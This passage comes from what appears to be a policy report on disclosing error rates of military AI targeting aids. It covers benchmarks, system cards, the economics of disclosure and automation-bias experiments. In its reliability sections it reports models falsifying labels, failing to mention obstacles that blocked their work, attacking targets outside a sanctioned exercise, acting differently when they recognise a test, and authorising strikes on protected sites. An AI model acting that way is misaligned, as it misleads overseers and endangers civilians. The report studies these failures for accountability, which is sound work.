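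The share of real targets among the objects a model examines can fall during a war. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, which reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If crews hit the obvious targets first, a smaller share of the remaining objects are real targets, so a larger share of the model's nominations are wrong even though the model has not changed. An error rate measured in the first week could be much too low by the fifth week.

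### Why one rate is not enough

Terrain affects how well language models plan, as well as how well detectors work. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored nine models on tactical decisions in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open country and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. A seller that quoted only the average would overstate either model's performance in cities, where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

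An enemy can also seek out the conditions in which a model fails. Suppose a detector misses 60 percent of trucks under camouflage nets and 5 percent of the rest. If one truck in ten has a net during the test, the detector misses 10.5 percent overall. If the enemy then covers eight in ten, the detector misses 49 percent. False information may do more damage than missing information. When Li and colleagues removed 40 percent of the information in each scenario, Claude's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When they replaced the same share with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, the score fell to 0.48.

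Changing the model can make old figures useless. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI compared with GPT-6 Astra, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of Apollo's task, about 200 times Astra's baseline rate. New versions can also get worse at some things. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's November models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. In a targeting cell, such a model could confidently assess a building without mentioning that the latest image never loaded.

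An integrator can change a model's failure rate by compressing it. Engineers often do this, storing the model's weights less precisely, so that it can run on a drone or laptop. Li and colleagues compressed three small models. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, complied with the laws of war in 31 percent of cases at normal precision and 7.5 percent after the heaviest compression. They did not compress the large models, whose compliance might fall less.

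Failure rates also depend on how instructions are worded. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier findings that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes models' decisions, and that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

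An average rate also doesn't show whether errors occur together. If 5 percent of a system's nominations are wrong and the errors are independent, a commander who receives 100 nominations a day will see ten or more wrong ones on about 3 percent of days. If the errors come from an outdated map of one district, there might be none for weeks and then dozens in one afternoon. Models can also share errors, so a second model may add little as a check. Two models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time will both be wrong on 0.25 percent of cases if their errors are independent. If the second model repeats 60 percent of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong on 3 percent of cases.

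Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were weak evidence.

### Tests of language models on military tasks

Recent public tests of language models cover military planning and law more than object detection in images. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on mission analysis. In this task, a military staff reads all the available documents and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some deliberately incomplete or contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items, which another model used to grade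 the models' briefs.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Briefs from the main group of models included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that a model had to infer. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners" where the documents named seven governments.

About 60 percent of the missing points were complete omissions, and under 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported statements. This is partly because the graders were checking whether each point was present, but a buyer who counted only false sentences would still miss most of these failures. The briefs also contained three to five mistakes each from a list the experts drew up, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth for completeness, so a buyer needs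 separate figures for omissions and mistakes.

No officers wrote briefs for comparison, so the results do not show whether models do this work worse than officers. A 3,000-word limit also kept the test from measuring some of what the models could do. The experts often disagreed about what counted as a failure. When four planners graded the same 190 items, they split evenly on 26. On the remaining items, the grading model agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time, but only 64 percent of the time on items about the worst mistakes, so the rates for those mistakes are the least certain. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, but they released every brief and verdict for others to check.

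Li and colleagues tested leading models from earlier in 2026, all of which now have successors. They measured how often each model's recommendation complied with the laws of war when a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied 31 to 39 percent of the time, and they frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

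Three of the tested models also graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers. In a check on 27 cases, the best individual graders agreed with human experts on 25. Their error rate, about 7 percent, is nearly as large as the 8 percent violation rate reported for Claude. Majority voting among the graders probably removed some errors, but the ranking of the models is still more reliable than the exact percentages.

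*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all now several generations old. In each crisis, one model played six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one country struck a civilian target in 16.7 percent of Gemini's runs, about a third of GPT-4o's and 66.7 percent of Llama's. With only 30 runs per model, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, roughly 7 to 34 percent for Gemini and 49 to 81 percent for Llama.

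These percentages also depend on what counts as one trial. Gemini averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per run, out of as many as 252 actions. A seller could truthfully report that the model struck civilian targets in 16.7 percent of crises or in about 0.4 percent of its actions. The seller therefore has to specify whether a stated rate counts errors per mission, per target or per decision.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 mostly older models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o got 95.4 percent right, although it had chosen civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs. The two tests differ in many ways, and Drinkall's list of actions may have encouraged such strikes. But a high score on legal knowledge is weak evidence that a model will obey the law when it chooses targets.

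### What system cards report about reliability

Much of the text in the leading developers' system cards is about whether a model is dangerous, rather than how often it makes mistakes in a customer's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and on whether the model can help to improve AI. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the two have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released. A government worried about misuse needs these results, but they do not help an officer decide whether to trust a list of targets.

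The GPT-6 Astra card has more on reliability, but its sections on safety, health, hallucination and alignment include no military task. OpenAI measured factual errors on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models, and warned that error rates on these difficult cases should be much higher than in normal use. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2 percent with Astra. An analyst cannot use either figure to determine how often Astra would invent a detail when summarising intercepted messages.

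The card's medical tests are its closest measure of high-stakes professional work. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, adjusted for answer length, on a test of tasks for clinicians. The score combines many criteria, so it does not mean that 35 percent of the answers were wrong or unsafe. OpenAI corrected Astra's medical scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the test incorrectly. A buyer who had written the original scores into a contract would have needed to know about the correction.

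OpenAI's replay of coding tasks is closer to what a buyer needs. The company took 54,218 tasks from its own employees' work and had Astra attempt the next step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, or 0.063 percent. OpenAI defined "serious" as something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. In the card, OpenAI describes the sample, gives the definition and some examples, and warns that use outside the company may differ. A military buyer needs the same information about its own tasks, with people checking a sample of the monitor's results.

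OpenAI also warns that a test with no failures does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings. This warning is honest, but a commander can't act on it without knowing which settings OpenAI has tested.

### A disclosure sheet for one targeting aid

The sheet below shows how a seller could describe a detector that marks military trucks in drone video. The product and all the figures are invented. Ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals.

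| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Marks military trucks in colour drone video for a trained analyst to review |
| Version | Model 4.2, uncompressed, with version 2.0 of the integrator's display and a confidence threshold of 0.7 |
| Conditions | Clear weather over towns in a temperate climate, with vehicles 1 to 3 kilometres from the camera |
| Sample | 4,000 vehicles from 48 flights by day and 12 at night, none of them in the training data; one in five was a military truck |
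| Trucks missed | Day: 48 of 600, or 8% (5–12%). Night: 50 of 200, or 25% (18–34%) |
| Other vehicles wrongly marked | Day: 72 of 2,400, or 3% (2–4%). Night: 88 of 800, or 11% (8–14%) |
| Share of marks that are wrong | If one vehicle in five is a military truck: 12% by day, 37% at night. If one in 50 is: 62% by day, 88% at night |
| Known failures, from separate daytime tests | Missed 31 of 50 trucks under camouflage nets, or 62% (48–74%). Marked 9 of 40 school buses as military, or 23% (12–38%) |
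| Rare failures | Marked none of 300 ambulances with visible red crosses; the true rate could be as high as 1% |
| Errors that occur together | 10 of the 72 wrong marks by day came from one flight over a bus depot |
| Untested | Snow, desert, infrared cameras, decoys, use without an analyst |
| The figures lapse if | The developer retrains or compresses the model; the integrator changes the threshold, camera or display; the enemy adopts new vehicles or camouflage; 12 months pass; or a monthly check of 200 non-military vehicles by day finds 12 or more wrong marks |

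A brochure could summarise the daytime results as "96 percent accurate", which is true of the 3,000 vehicles filmed by day. But the sheet shows that most of the tool's marks would be wrong in a city where only one vehicle in 50 is a military truck, so the figure could mislead a unit there. A commander might still find the tool useful for telling analysts where to look, but not for approving strikes.

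The main intervals treat the 4,000 vehicles as 2,000 independent trials, because vehicles filmed on the same flight have much in common. Without that adjustment, the interval for trucks missed at night would be about 20 to 31 percent instead of 18 to 34. The night figures are less certain because they come from only 12 flights. A buyer that expects to fly mostly at night could ask for more testing before signing.

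The monthly check tests whether the figures still hold. If the true rate of wrong marks by day is still 3 percent and the 200 vehicles come from separate scenes, the check will find 12 or more wrong marks by chance in about one month in 50. If the rate has doubled to 6 percent, the check will find that many in a little over half of months. A larger sample would detect the increase sooner but take more of the analysts' time.

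The developer could fill in most of the sheet, but the military would have to estimate the share of vehicles that are targets. Operators would need a much shorter version, perhaps one line beside each mark. Experiments would be needed to learn how they respond to a stated rate.

### Objections from secrecy

A developer may be unable to test its model on the military's own data, because the data are classified and its staff lack clearances. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had experts write synthetic planning documents for MA-Bench because real ones are too sensitive to use. A developer could do the same, and the Pentagon could run a smaller set of real cases on its own network and send back only the counts. If the model failed on 8 percent of the synthetic cases and 20 percent of the real ones, the sheet should report both and advise users to rely on the 20 percent. The Pentagon would have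 to keep some test material private, because future models may train on the MA-Bench documents, which are now public, and might then score well partly from memory.

The more serious objection is that a list of failures helps the enemy. An army that learns from the list that nets hide its trucks from the model will buy more nets. But the seller has to inform only the buyer, so the Pentagon can classify the list and restrict who sees it. An enemy can also discover the weakness without the list by experimenting or, if the model has open weights, by downloading a copy and testing it. If the Pentagon's own operators don't know about the weakness, they will keep assuming a road is empty when the model marks nothing on it.

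Some weaknesses are more sensitive, such as a particular paint pattern that makes a truck invisible to the model. The developer could give the program office the details and warn operators only that a truck may be present even where the model marks nothing. This leaves some risk of a leak, which increases with each person who reads the details. If the developer can fix a weakness within days, it may be sensible to tell very few people until it is fixed.

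Developers may also object that the sheet would reveal trade secrets, but error counts reveal much less about how a model works than its weights or training data would. A competitor could use a poor figure in its sales pitch, so the Pentagon can agree in the contract to keep the sheet confidential.

Developers guard their training data closely, so testers may struggle to find out whether it includes their test images. The developer could search its own data for copies of the images and certify the result without handing over the data. A knowingly false certificate could expose the developer to a suit under the False Claims Act.

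## What economic theory predicts about disclosure and prohibition

A developer that could fill in a disclosure sheet may still prefer to leave it blank. Since about 1980, economists have studied when sellers voluntarily reveal bad facts about their products, and what happens when the law requires them to. Most of the models concern consumer goods that may harm the buyer, so they need some changes to fit a system that chooses targets.

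### When buyers assume the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie, but may stay silent or say that the box contains "at least" some number. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have mentioned them. Grossman used the example to show that even a monopolist does best by telling the whole truth to buyers who reason this way. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, also found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Economists call this process unraveling.

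Five developers might sell target detectors with error rates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent. The Pentagon would pay $100 million for a perfect detector and $5 million less for each percentage point of error. If it cannot tell the five apart, it offers each developer $70 million, the value of an average detector. The best developer proves its 2 percent rate to get $90 million instead. The other four average 7 percent, so the offer to them falls to $65 million, and the developer with the 4 percent rate now gains by disclosing. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and the Pentagon can infer its error rate. This result depends on a law against lying, such as the False Claims Act, but doesn't require a disclosure law.

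Grossman showed that when quality is too costly to prove, a full warranty can signal it instead, because buyers can infer that a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns expects them. But standard federal terms for commercial products normally exclude the losses that matter most in targeting, so buyers can infer little from a developer's refusal to cover those losses.

### Where military AI departs from the model

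*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unraveling, several of which are doubtful for military AI. One is that disclosure costs nothing. If each developer had to spend $12 million on realistic footage and expert graders to prove its error rate, the best two would still disclose. The third would not, because it would keep only $58 million of the $70 million it received, and it could get $60 million by staying silent along with the two worse developers. The Pentagon can make disclosure more likely by supplying the footage or running the test itself.

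The buyer also has to know that the seller has the data. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that a firm with bad results can pass for one that never tested. If half of the detector developers have not tested, and the Pentagon cannot tell which, it will pay about $66 million for a detector whose maker says nothing. The developers with 8 and 10 percent error rates then do better by hiding their results. This problem is realistic for general-purpose models, because a developer can plausibly say it has never tested its model on drone video.

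Grossman thought that a buyer who needs a few specific facts can ask for them, but conceded that this fails when the buyer doesn't know what to ask. A program office will probably ask about night footage, but may not think to ask whether the model's output indicates that an image failed to load. In the economic model in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), a seller is less likely to disclose a defect when more buyers are unaware that it could exist.

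Buyers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which players with private information revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Military users seldom get that feedback, because they often do not learn which outputs were wrong.

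*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) notes that a buyer can turn voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure by asking whether the seller investigated and got bad news, if the law requires a truthful answer. A contracting officer could therefore impose much of a disclosure duty without waiting for Congress. Even the answer "we have not tested that" would be useful, because it would show that the seller doesn't know rather than that it is hiding bad results.

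The unraveling argument also assumes that quality has one dimension, but a model's error rate varies by task. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that sellers forced to disclose one dimension may neglect the others, and that hospital report cards can encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. A developer that had to disclose only a target detector's false alarm rate could lower it by letting the detector miss more real targets.

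### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Grossman took the seller's knowledge as given. But a developer chooses what to test, and it may test less if it has to reveal the results. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) was among the first papers to analyse this. If all sellers obey a duty to disclose, they stay silent only when they don't know, so buyers no longer treat silence as a bad sign. The government contractor defense creates a similar incentive to test less, because its warning condition covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about.

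Polinsky and Shavell give an example, stated here in dollars. A product has a 25 percent chance of doing $4 of harm to its user and a 75 percent chance of doing $6. Nine in ten customers would value a harmless version at $5, and the rest at $7. Testing costs 20 cents per potential customer for half of the firms and $1 for the other half.

An untested product does $5.50 of harm on average, so under mandatory disclosure only one customer in ten buys it, for $1.50. That earns the firm 15 cents per potential customer. If the firm tests the product, it can sell to everyone for $1 after a good result, but only to the same one in ten, also for $1, after a bad one. With the test, it therefore earns about 33 cents per potential customer on average, 18 cents more than without it, so a 20-cent test is not worth running.

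If firms may withhold test results, a firm with a bad result can pass as one that did not test and charge $1.29. Customers are then more suspicious of every firm that reports no result, so firms that do not test earn less. Both effects make testing more attractive.

| Cents per potential customer, rounded | Firms must disclose | Firms may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings without a test | 15 | 13 |
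| Earnings with a test, before its cost | 33 | 35 |
| Gain from testing | 18 | 22 |
| Firms that test | None | Those with a 20-cent test |
| Net benefit to society | 15 | 16 |

Society gains from letting firms stay silent because some firms discover that their product is the safer kind, and nine in ten customers can then buy something they would have wrongly avoided. But if the chance of the lower harm is 80 percent, the firms with cheap tests run them whether or not they must disclose the results. Mandatory disclosure then produces a net benefit of 79 cents, compared with 70 cents if firms may stay silent. So the better rule depends on whether a duty to disclose would stop firms from testing.

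Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) was more favourable to mandatory disclosure by sellers. According to Bar-Gill and Porat, that result depends on the seller having all the bargaining power and knowing no more than the buyer before it investigates. Neither condition fits a developer negotiating with the Pentagon very well. A seller with less bargaining power gets only part of a test's value. For example, if a test is worth $30 million in total but only $15 million to the developer, the developer will not pay $20 million for it.

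Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a rule that requires disclosure only after the parties sign. The seller then has less to fear from a bad result, so it investigates more than it would if it had to disclose before signing, and the buyer still learns about the problem in time to take precautions. The Pentagon might pay too much for a detector, but it would at least learn not to rely on it at night. The rule works only if the buyer cannot cancel the contract over what the seller discloses, which Congress might find hard to accept.

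### Requiring the test as well

Polinsky and Shavell write that if the government could perfectly regulate testing, requiring disclosure too would be desirable. A developer that has to test its model on night footage cannot avoid disclosing poor results by skipping the test.

It is hard to decide how much testing to require. In the example with the 25 percent chance of lower harm, a rule that every firm must test would drive the firms whose tests cost $1 out of the market, and the net benefit would fall from 15 cents to about 9 cents. Actual testing rules tend to be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

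The Pentagon has an advantage over a consumer regulator because it can name the tasks it cares about, pay for the tests and see what they cost. It would have to pay the same amount for each test whatever the result. It should also design the tests itself, since *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide.

Raising the penalties for concealment could make sellers disclose less often. This happens in the model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), both when the damages for withholding information rise and when sellers are more likely to be caught. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has disclosed nothing.

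### Harm to people outside the sale

Polinsky and Shavell consider only harm to the buyer. Civilians near a target have no part in the sale, and a fully informed Pentagon may accept an error rate that those civilians would not.

Suppose each strike that a targeting aid makes possible is worth $50,000 to the Pentagon, and each wrong one costs it $1 million in wasted munitions, investigations and lost support. The Pentagon gains from using the aid as long as fewer than 5 percent of strikes are wrong. If each wrong strike also does $9 million of harm to civilians, the aid does more good than harm only when the error rate is below 0.5 percent. Honestly disclosing a rate of 3 percent would not prevent any of the strikes, because the Pentagon would still gain from using the aid. If the Pentagon had feared a rate of 6 percent, the disclosure would lead to strikes it would otherwise have avoided.

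The Pentagon does give some weight to civilian harm. The law of war requires precautions, and many officers would take them anyway. If *w* is that weight, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (full concern), the highest error rate it would accept in this example is 50,000 / (1,000,000 + 9,000,000*w*). When *w* is 0.5, that rate is about 0.9 percent. Disclosure protects people better when the buyer cares more about them, so it should do more to prevent friendly fire than to protect foreign civilians. Congress and the public could push the Pentagon to give civilians more weight, but secrecy makes this harder.

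Liability could prevent the sale even if the Pentagon gave no weight to harm to civilians. At a 3 percent error rate, a developer that had to pay $9 million for each wrong strike would need to charge an extra $270,000 per strike, and the Pentagon would not pay that for a benefit of $50,000. But foreign civilians can rarely sue, so the case for a prohibition is strongest where the victims are outside the sale and cannot get compensation.

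Even then, a prohibition helps only if whatever replaces the system is safer. If officers working without the aid would order the same strikes and get 5 percent of them wrong, banning an aid with a 3 percent error rate would kill more civilians. A developer's interests also differ from those of civilians, so it may forbid too few uses because it wants to protect its sales, or too many because it wants to protect its reputation.

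### Whether a seller can enforce its terms

A buyer has reason to obey a use prohibition if the expected loss from breaking it, meaning the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain from the forbidden use. A seller that cannot read its customer's prompts has to rely on leaks and news reports to catch a breach. It could use technical blocks instead, but the model may be unable to distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones. For example, the same list of vehicles might be for an exercise or an air strike.

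*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines how the threat of losing future business can make firms keep their promises. The threat of losing future supplies can also restrain a buyer, depending on how badly it needs the seller. Suppose a forbidden use is worth $20 million to the Pentagon and losing the model would cost it $100 million. A greater than 20 percent chance of being caught and cut off is then enough to deter it. If it can switch to a rival's model for $10 million, it gains from the forbidden use even if the seller is certain to find out.

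The Pentagon can also avoid a contractual prohibition by buying from another developer, as it did in 2026. If each of five suitable developers had an independent 80 percent chance of insisting on the prohibition, all five would do so only 33 percent of the time. When one gives in, the prohibition only changes which model the Pentagon uses. If the rival's model makes more mistakes, the original developer's refusal makes matters worse. A statute that binds the Pentagon avoids this problem because it applies whichever model the Pentagon buys.

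Competition usually encourages disclosure, because one developer's published error rate makes its rivals' silence look suspicious. But Dranove and Jin describe a model in which two competing firms both stay silent, even though disclosure is free, because disclosing would start a price war.

### Bright lines and case-by-case judgment

A prohibition is a clear rule against a whole category of uses. The alternative is for officials to judge each use separately, using the error rates to help them.

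In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals for weapons that choose their own targets, ten would each do some good and the other 90 would each do the same amount of harm. Reviewers who approve nine of the good proposals do better than a ban if they approve fewer than nine of the bad ones. If each bad proposal does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, approving even one bad proposal makes the reviewers do worse than a ban. But if half of the proposals are good, and harm and benefit are equal again, even fairly careless reviewers do better than a ban.

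Outright bans are also useful when a tolerable failure rate is too low to measure, because they don't depend on confirming that rate, which can take tens of thousands of trials. An insider can recognise a breach of "no weapon that selects its own targets" more easily than a breach of "no use where the error rate exceeds 1 percent". But the buyer may redefine its weapons to fall just outside the ban, and a ban based on today's error rates may stay in force after those rates have changed.

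Lawmakers could let a ban lapse once a developer proves that its system meets a stated standard, much as a drug maker must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The developer then has a strong reason to test, because it can't earn anything from the banned use without that proof.

### Facts that would favour one or the other

The choice between disclosure and prohibition depends on facts that theory cannot supply.

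| What matters | Favours disclosure | Favours prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| How users respond to an error rate | They check more, or avoid the system where it is unreliable | They ignore the rate or misunderstand it |
| How much the buyer cares about outsiders | Nearly as much as about its own losses | Very little |
| Whether tests can establish an acceptable failure rate | An affordable number of trials is enough | The rate is too low or changes too quickly |
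| Whether anyone can detect a forbidden use | Breaches stay secret | Insiders, auditors or technical checks reveal them |
| What rival suppliers do | Some will sell without the restriction | None will, or a law binds the buyer |
| How the uses within a category differ | Many are beneficial, and reviewers can identify them | Nearly all are harmful, or mistakes are catastrophic |

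## Experiments on whether knowing the error rate improves decisions

An honest error rate protects people only if someone acts on it. Psychologists have tested whether people act on error rates, mostly by giving volunteers an imperfect aid, telling some of them how often it errs and comparing their decisions. Telling people the actual rate usually helps them rely on a simple aid more sensibly. Vague assurances help less, and some explanations make people trust an aid too much.

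### A rifle-mounted aid that recognises only friends

Some of the closest evidence comes from a Canadian military research project on friendly fire. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes the device the project studied. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

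How readily the soldier should fire then depends on the aid's reliability. Let *r* be the share of targets giving no reply that are enemies, and let *C* be how many times worse it is to shoot a friend than to let an enemy go. If we leave out civilians for simplicity, the soldier should fire only if what they see is at least *C* × (1 − *r*)/*r* times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If *C* is 10, this threshold is 2.5 when *r* is 80 percent and 5 when *r* is 67 percent. A soldier who believes *r* is 80 percent when it is really 67 percent will fire on evidence half as strong as it should be.

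In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated combat identification task and an automated aid that did one job. They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants what it was, as a single number. Those participants adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than the others, who had trouble estimating the aid's reliability. People tended to rely on an aid they trusted, but their beliefs about its reliability did not closely match how much they relied on it.

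The Toronto group also tested showing the aid's reliability on screen during the task (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011). One design was a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. The fading graphic made people better at telling friends from enemies. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when these appeared separately. So even if a seller supplies an accurate rate, a poor display by the integrator can keep users from benefiting from it.

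In another of the group's experiments, people's trust in the aid changed with how they activated it and the form of its answer, but their reliance on it generally did not. So simulator results may not carry over exactly to the equipment soldiers receive.

### When disclosure changes trust but not skill

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked people to find mines in sonar images. The participants worked without help, then with a recognition system set to a lower or a higher false alarm rate. The researchers told only one of the two groups that the rate had changed.

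In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, the thesis behind the article, Knocton (2020) found that informed participants trusted the system more and were more consistent in how readily they called something a mine. But knowing the error rate did not make them better at telling mines from other objects. When the system had the higher false alarm rate, people did worse than they had without it. The best response to learning that rate would have been to change the setting or switch the system off, but an operator may not have the authority to do either.

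Soldiers seem to adjust to an aid's tendencies, but not enough. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) had 28 soldiers look for human targets in a virtual environment. The aid marked possible targets, and the researchers varied whether it was more likely to mark enemies or friends. A mark from an aid that mostly finds enemies is some evidence of an enemy. The soldiers took this into account but adjusted less than they should have, a common pattern that psychologists call "sluggish beta". The aid still helped them find more targets, especially at night.

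Hollands told Motherboard (*Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*) that participants were more likely to identify targets in line with the aid's bias when the researchers had told them about that bias. Disclosure may therefore reduce the sluggishness, though it probably won't remove it.

### Explanations and warnings

A seller might prefer to explain why its system fails rather than give its error rate. Dzindolet and colleagues tested the effect of such an explanation in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma decided whether each of a series of photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

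The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained that it might err by mistaking other things, such as the shading of a tree, for a person. This explanation increased the students' trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when neither was warranted.

This result makes disclosure harder. The statement "The model sometimes confuses buses with troop carriers" is true and sounds candid, but it may reassure an operator by making the mistake understandable. It also omits how often this happens, which could be one bus in 1,000 or one in four. The Army's 1991 warning to Patriot crews about "very long run times" likewise gave no number.

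The strength of a warning also matters. In experiments on computer-aided cancer detection, telling people beforehand about the aid's drawbacks did not stop them from relying on it too much. A more forceful warning with clearer instructions reduced this over-reliance. Both warnings were much stronger than a sentence on page 40 of a system card.

### Telling people that a system is well tested

Contracts and brochures often say that a product has been extensively tested. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) measured how that claim affected about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

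Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an aid and could change their answer. The researchers described the aid as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. In some rounds, the aid had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, while in others it was still in testing.

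Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time overall. Describing an AI aid as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The description mattered more to participants who already trusted AI and to those who had done best in practice. Those with a perfect practice score switched about 20 percent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 percent when it was described as still in testing.

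General knowledge of AI had a larger effect. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators rely on AI more, although the survey did not test one.

This experiment shows how persuasive an assurance is, not whether accurate information improves decisions. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "extensively tested" aid was no more accurate than the other one. Trusting it more was sensible given what participants knew, but they gained nothing by it. If they had been told the error rate, they would have had reason to ignore both aids.

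### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

The cadets paid much more attention than the civilians to the description of testing. Counting human and AI aids together, the cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials for extensively tested aids and 4.6 percent for aids still in testing. The civilians' figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These figures seem to be shares of all aided trials, because each pair adds up to roughly the overall switching rate reported for that group, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians. The true switching rates would then be about twice as high, but the contrast between the groups would remain.

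Cadets were also less likely than civilians to switch to an AI aid's wrong answer. In easier trials, the paper's statistical model estimates that chance at 8 percent for cadets (95 percent interval 4 to 12 percent) and 18 percent for civilians (15 to 21 percent).

Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that training may reduce excessive trust without reducing excessive distrust. That conclusion is shaky because the cadets' figure appears to include many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to switch. The figure is based on 516 trials, and the cadets would have had only about 520 easy trials with an AI aid in total.

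It is also hard to attribute the cadets' better results to their training. During practice, the cadets got 77 percent correct and the civilians got 52 percent, about the same as guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but it cannot adjust for everything else that distinguishes people who choose West Point and get in. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets did. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

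### Clinicians and language models

Medical researchers have run larger experiments with working professionals. Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing trouble. The clinicians got 73 percent of diagnoses right unaided. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Showing them which part of the chest X-ray had influenced the model should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by about 9 points. The small difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

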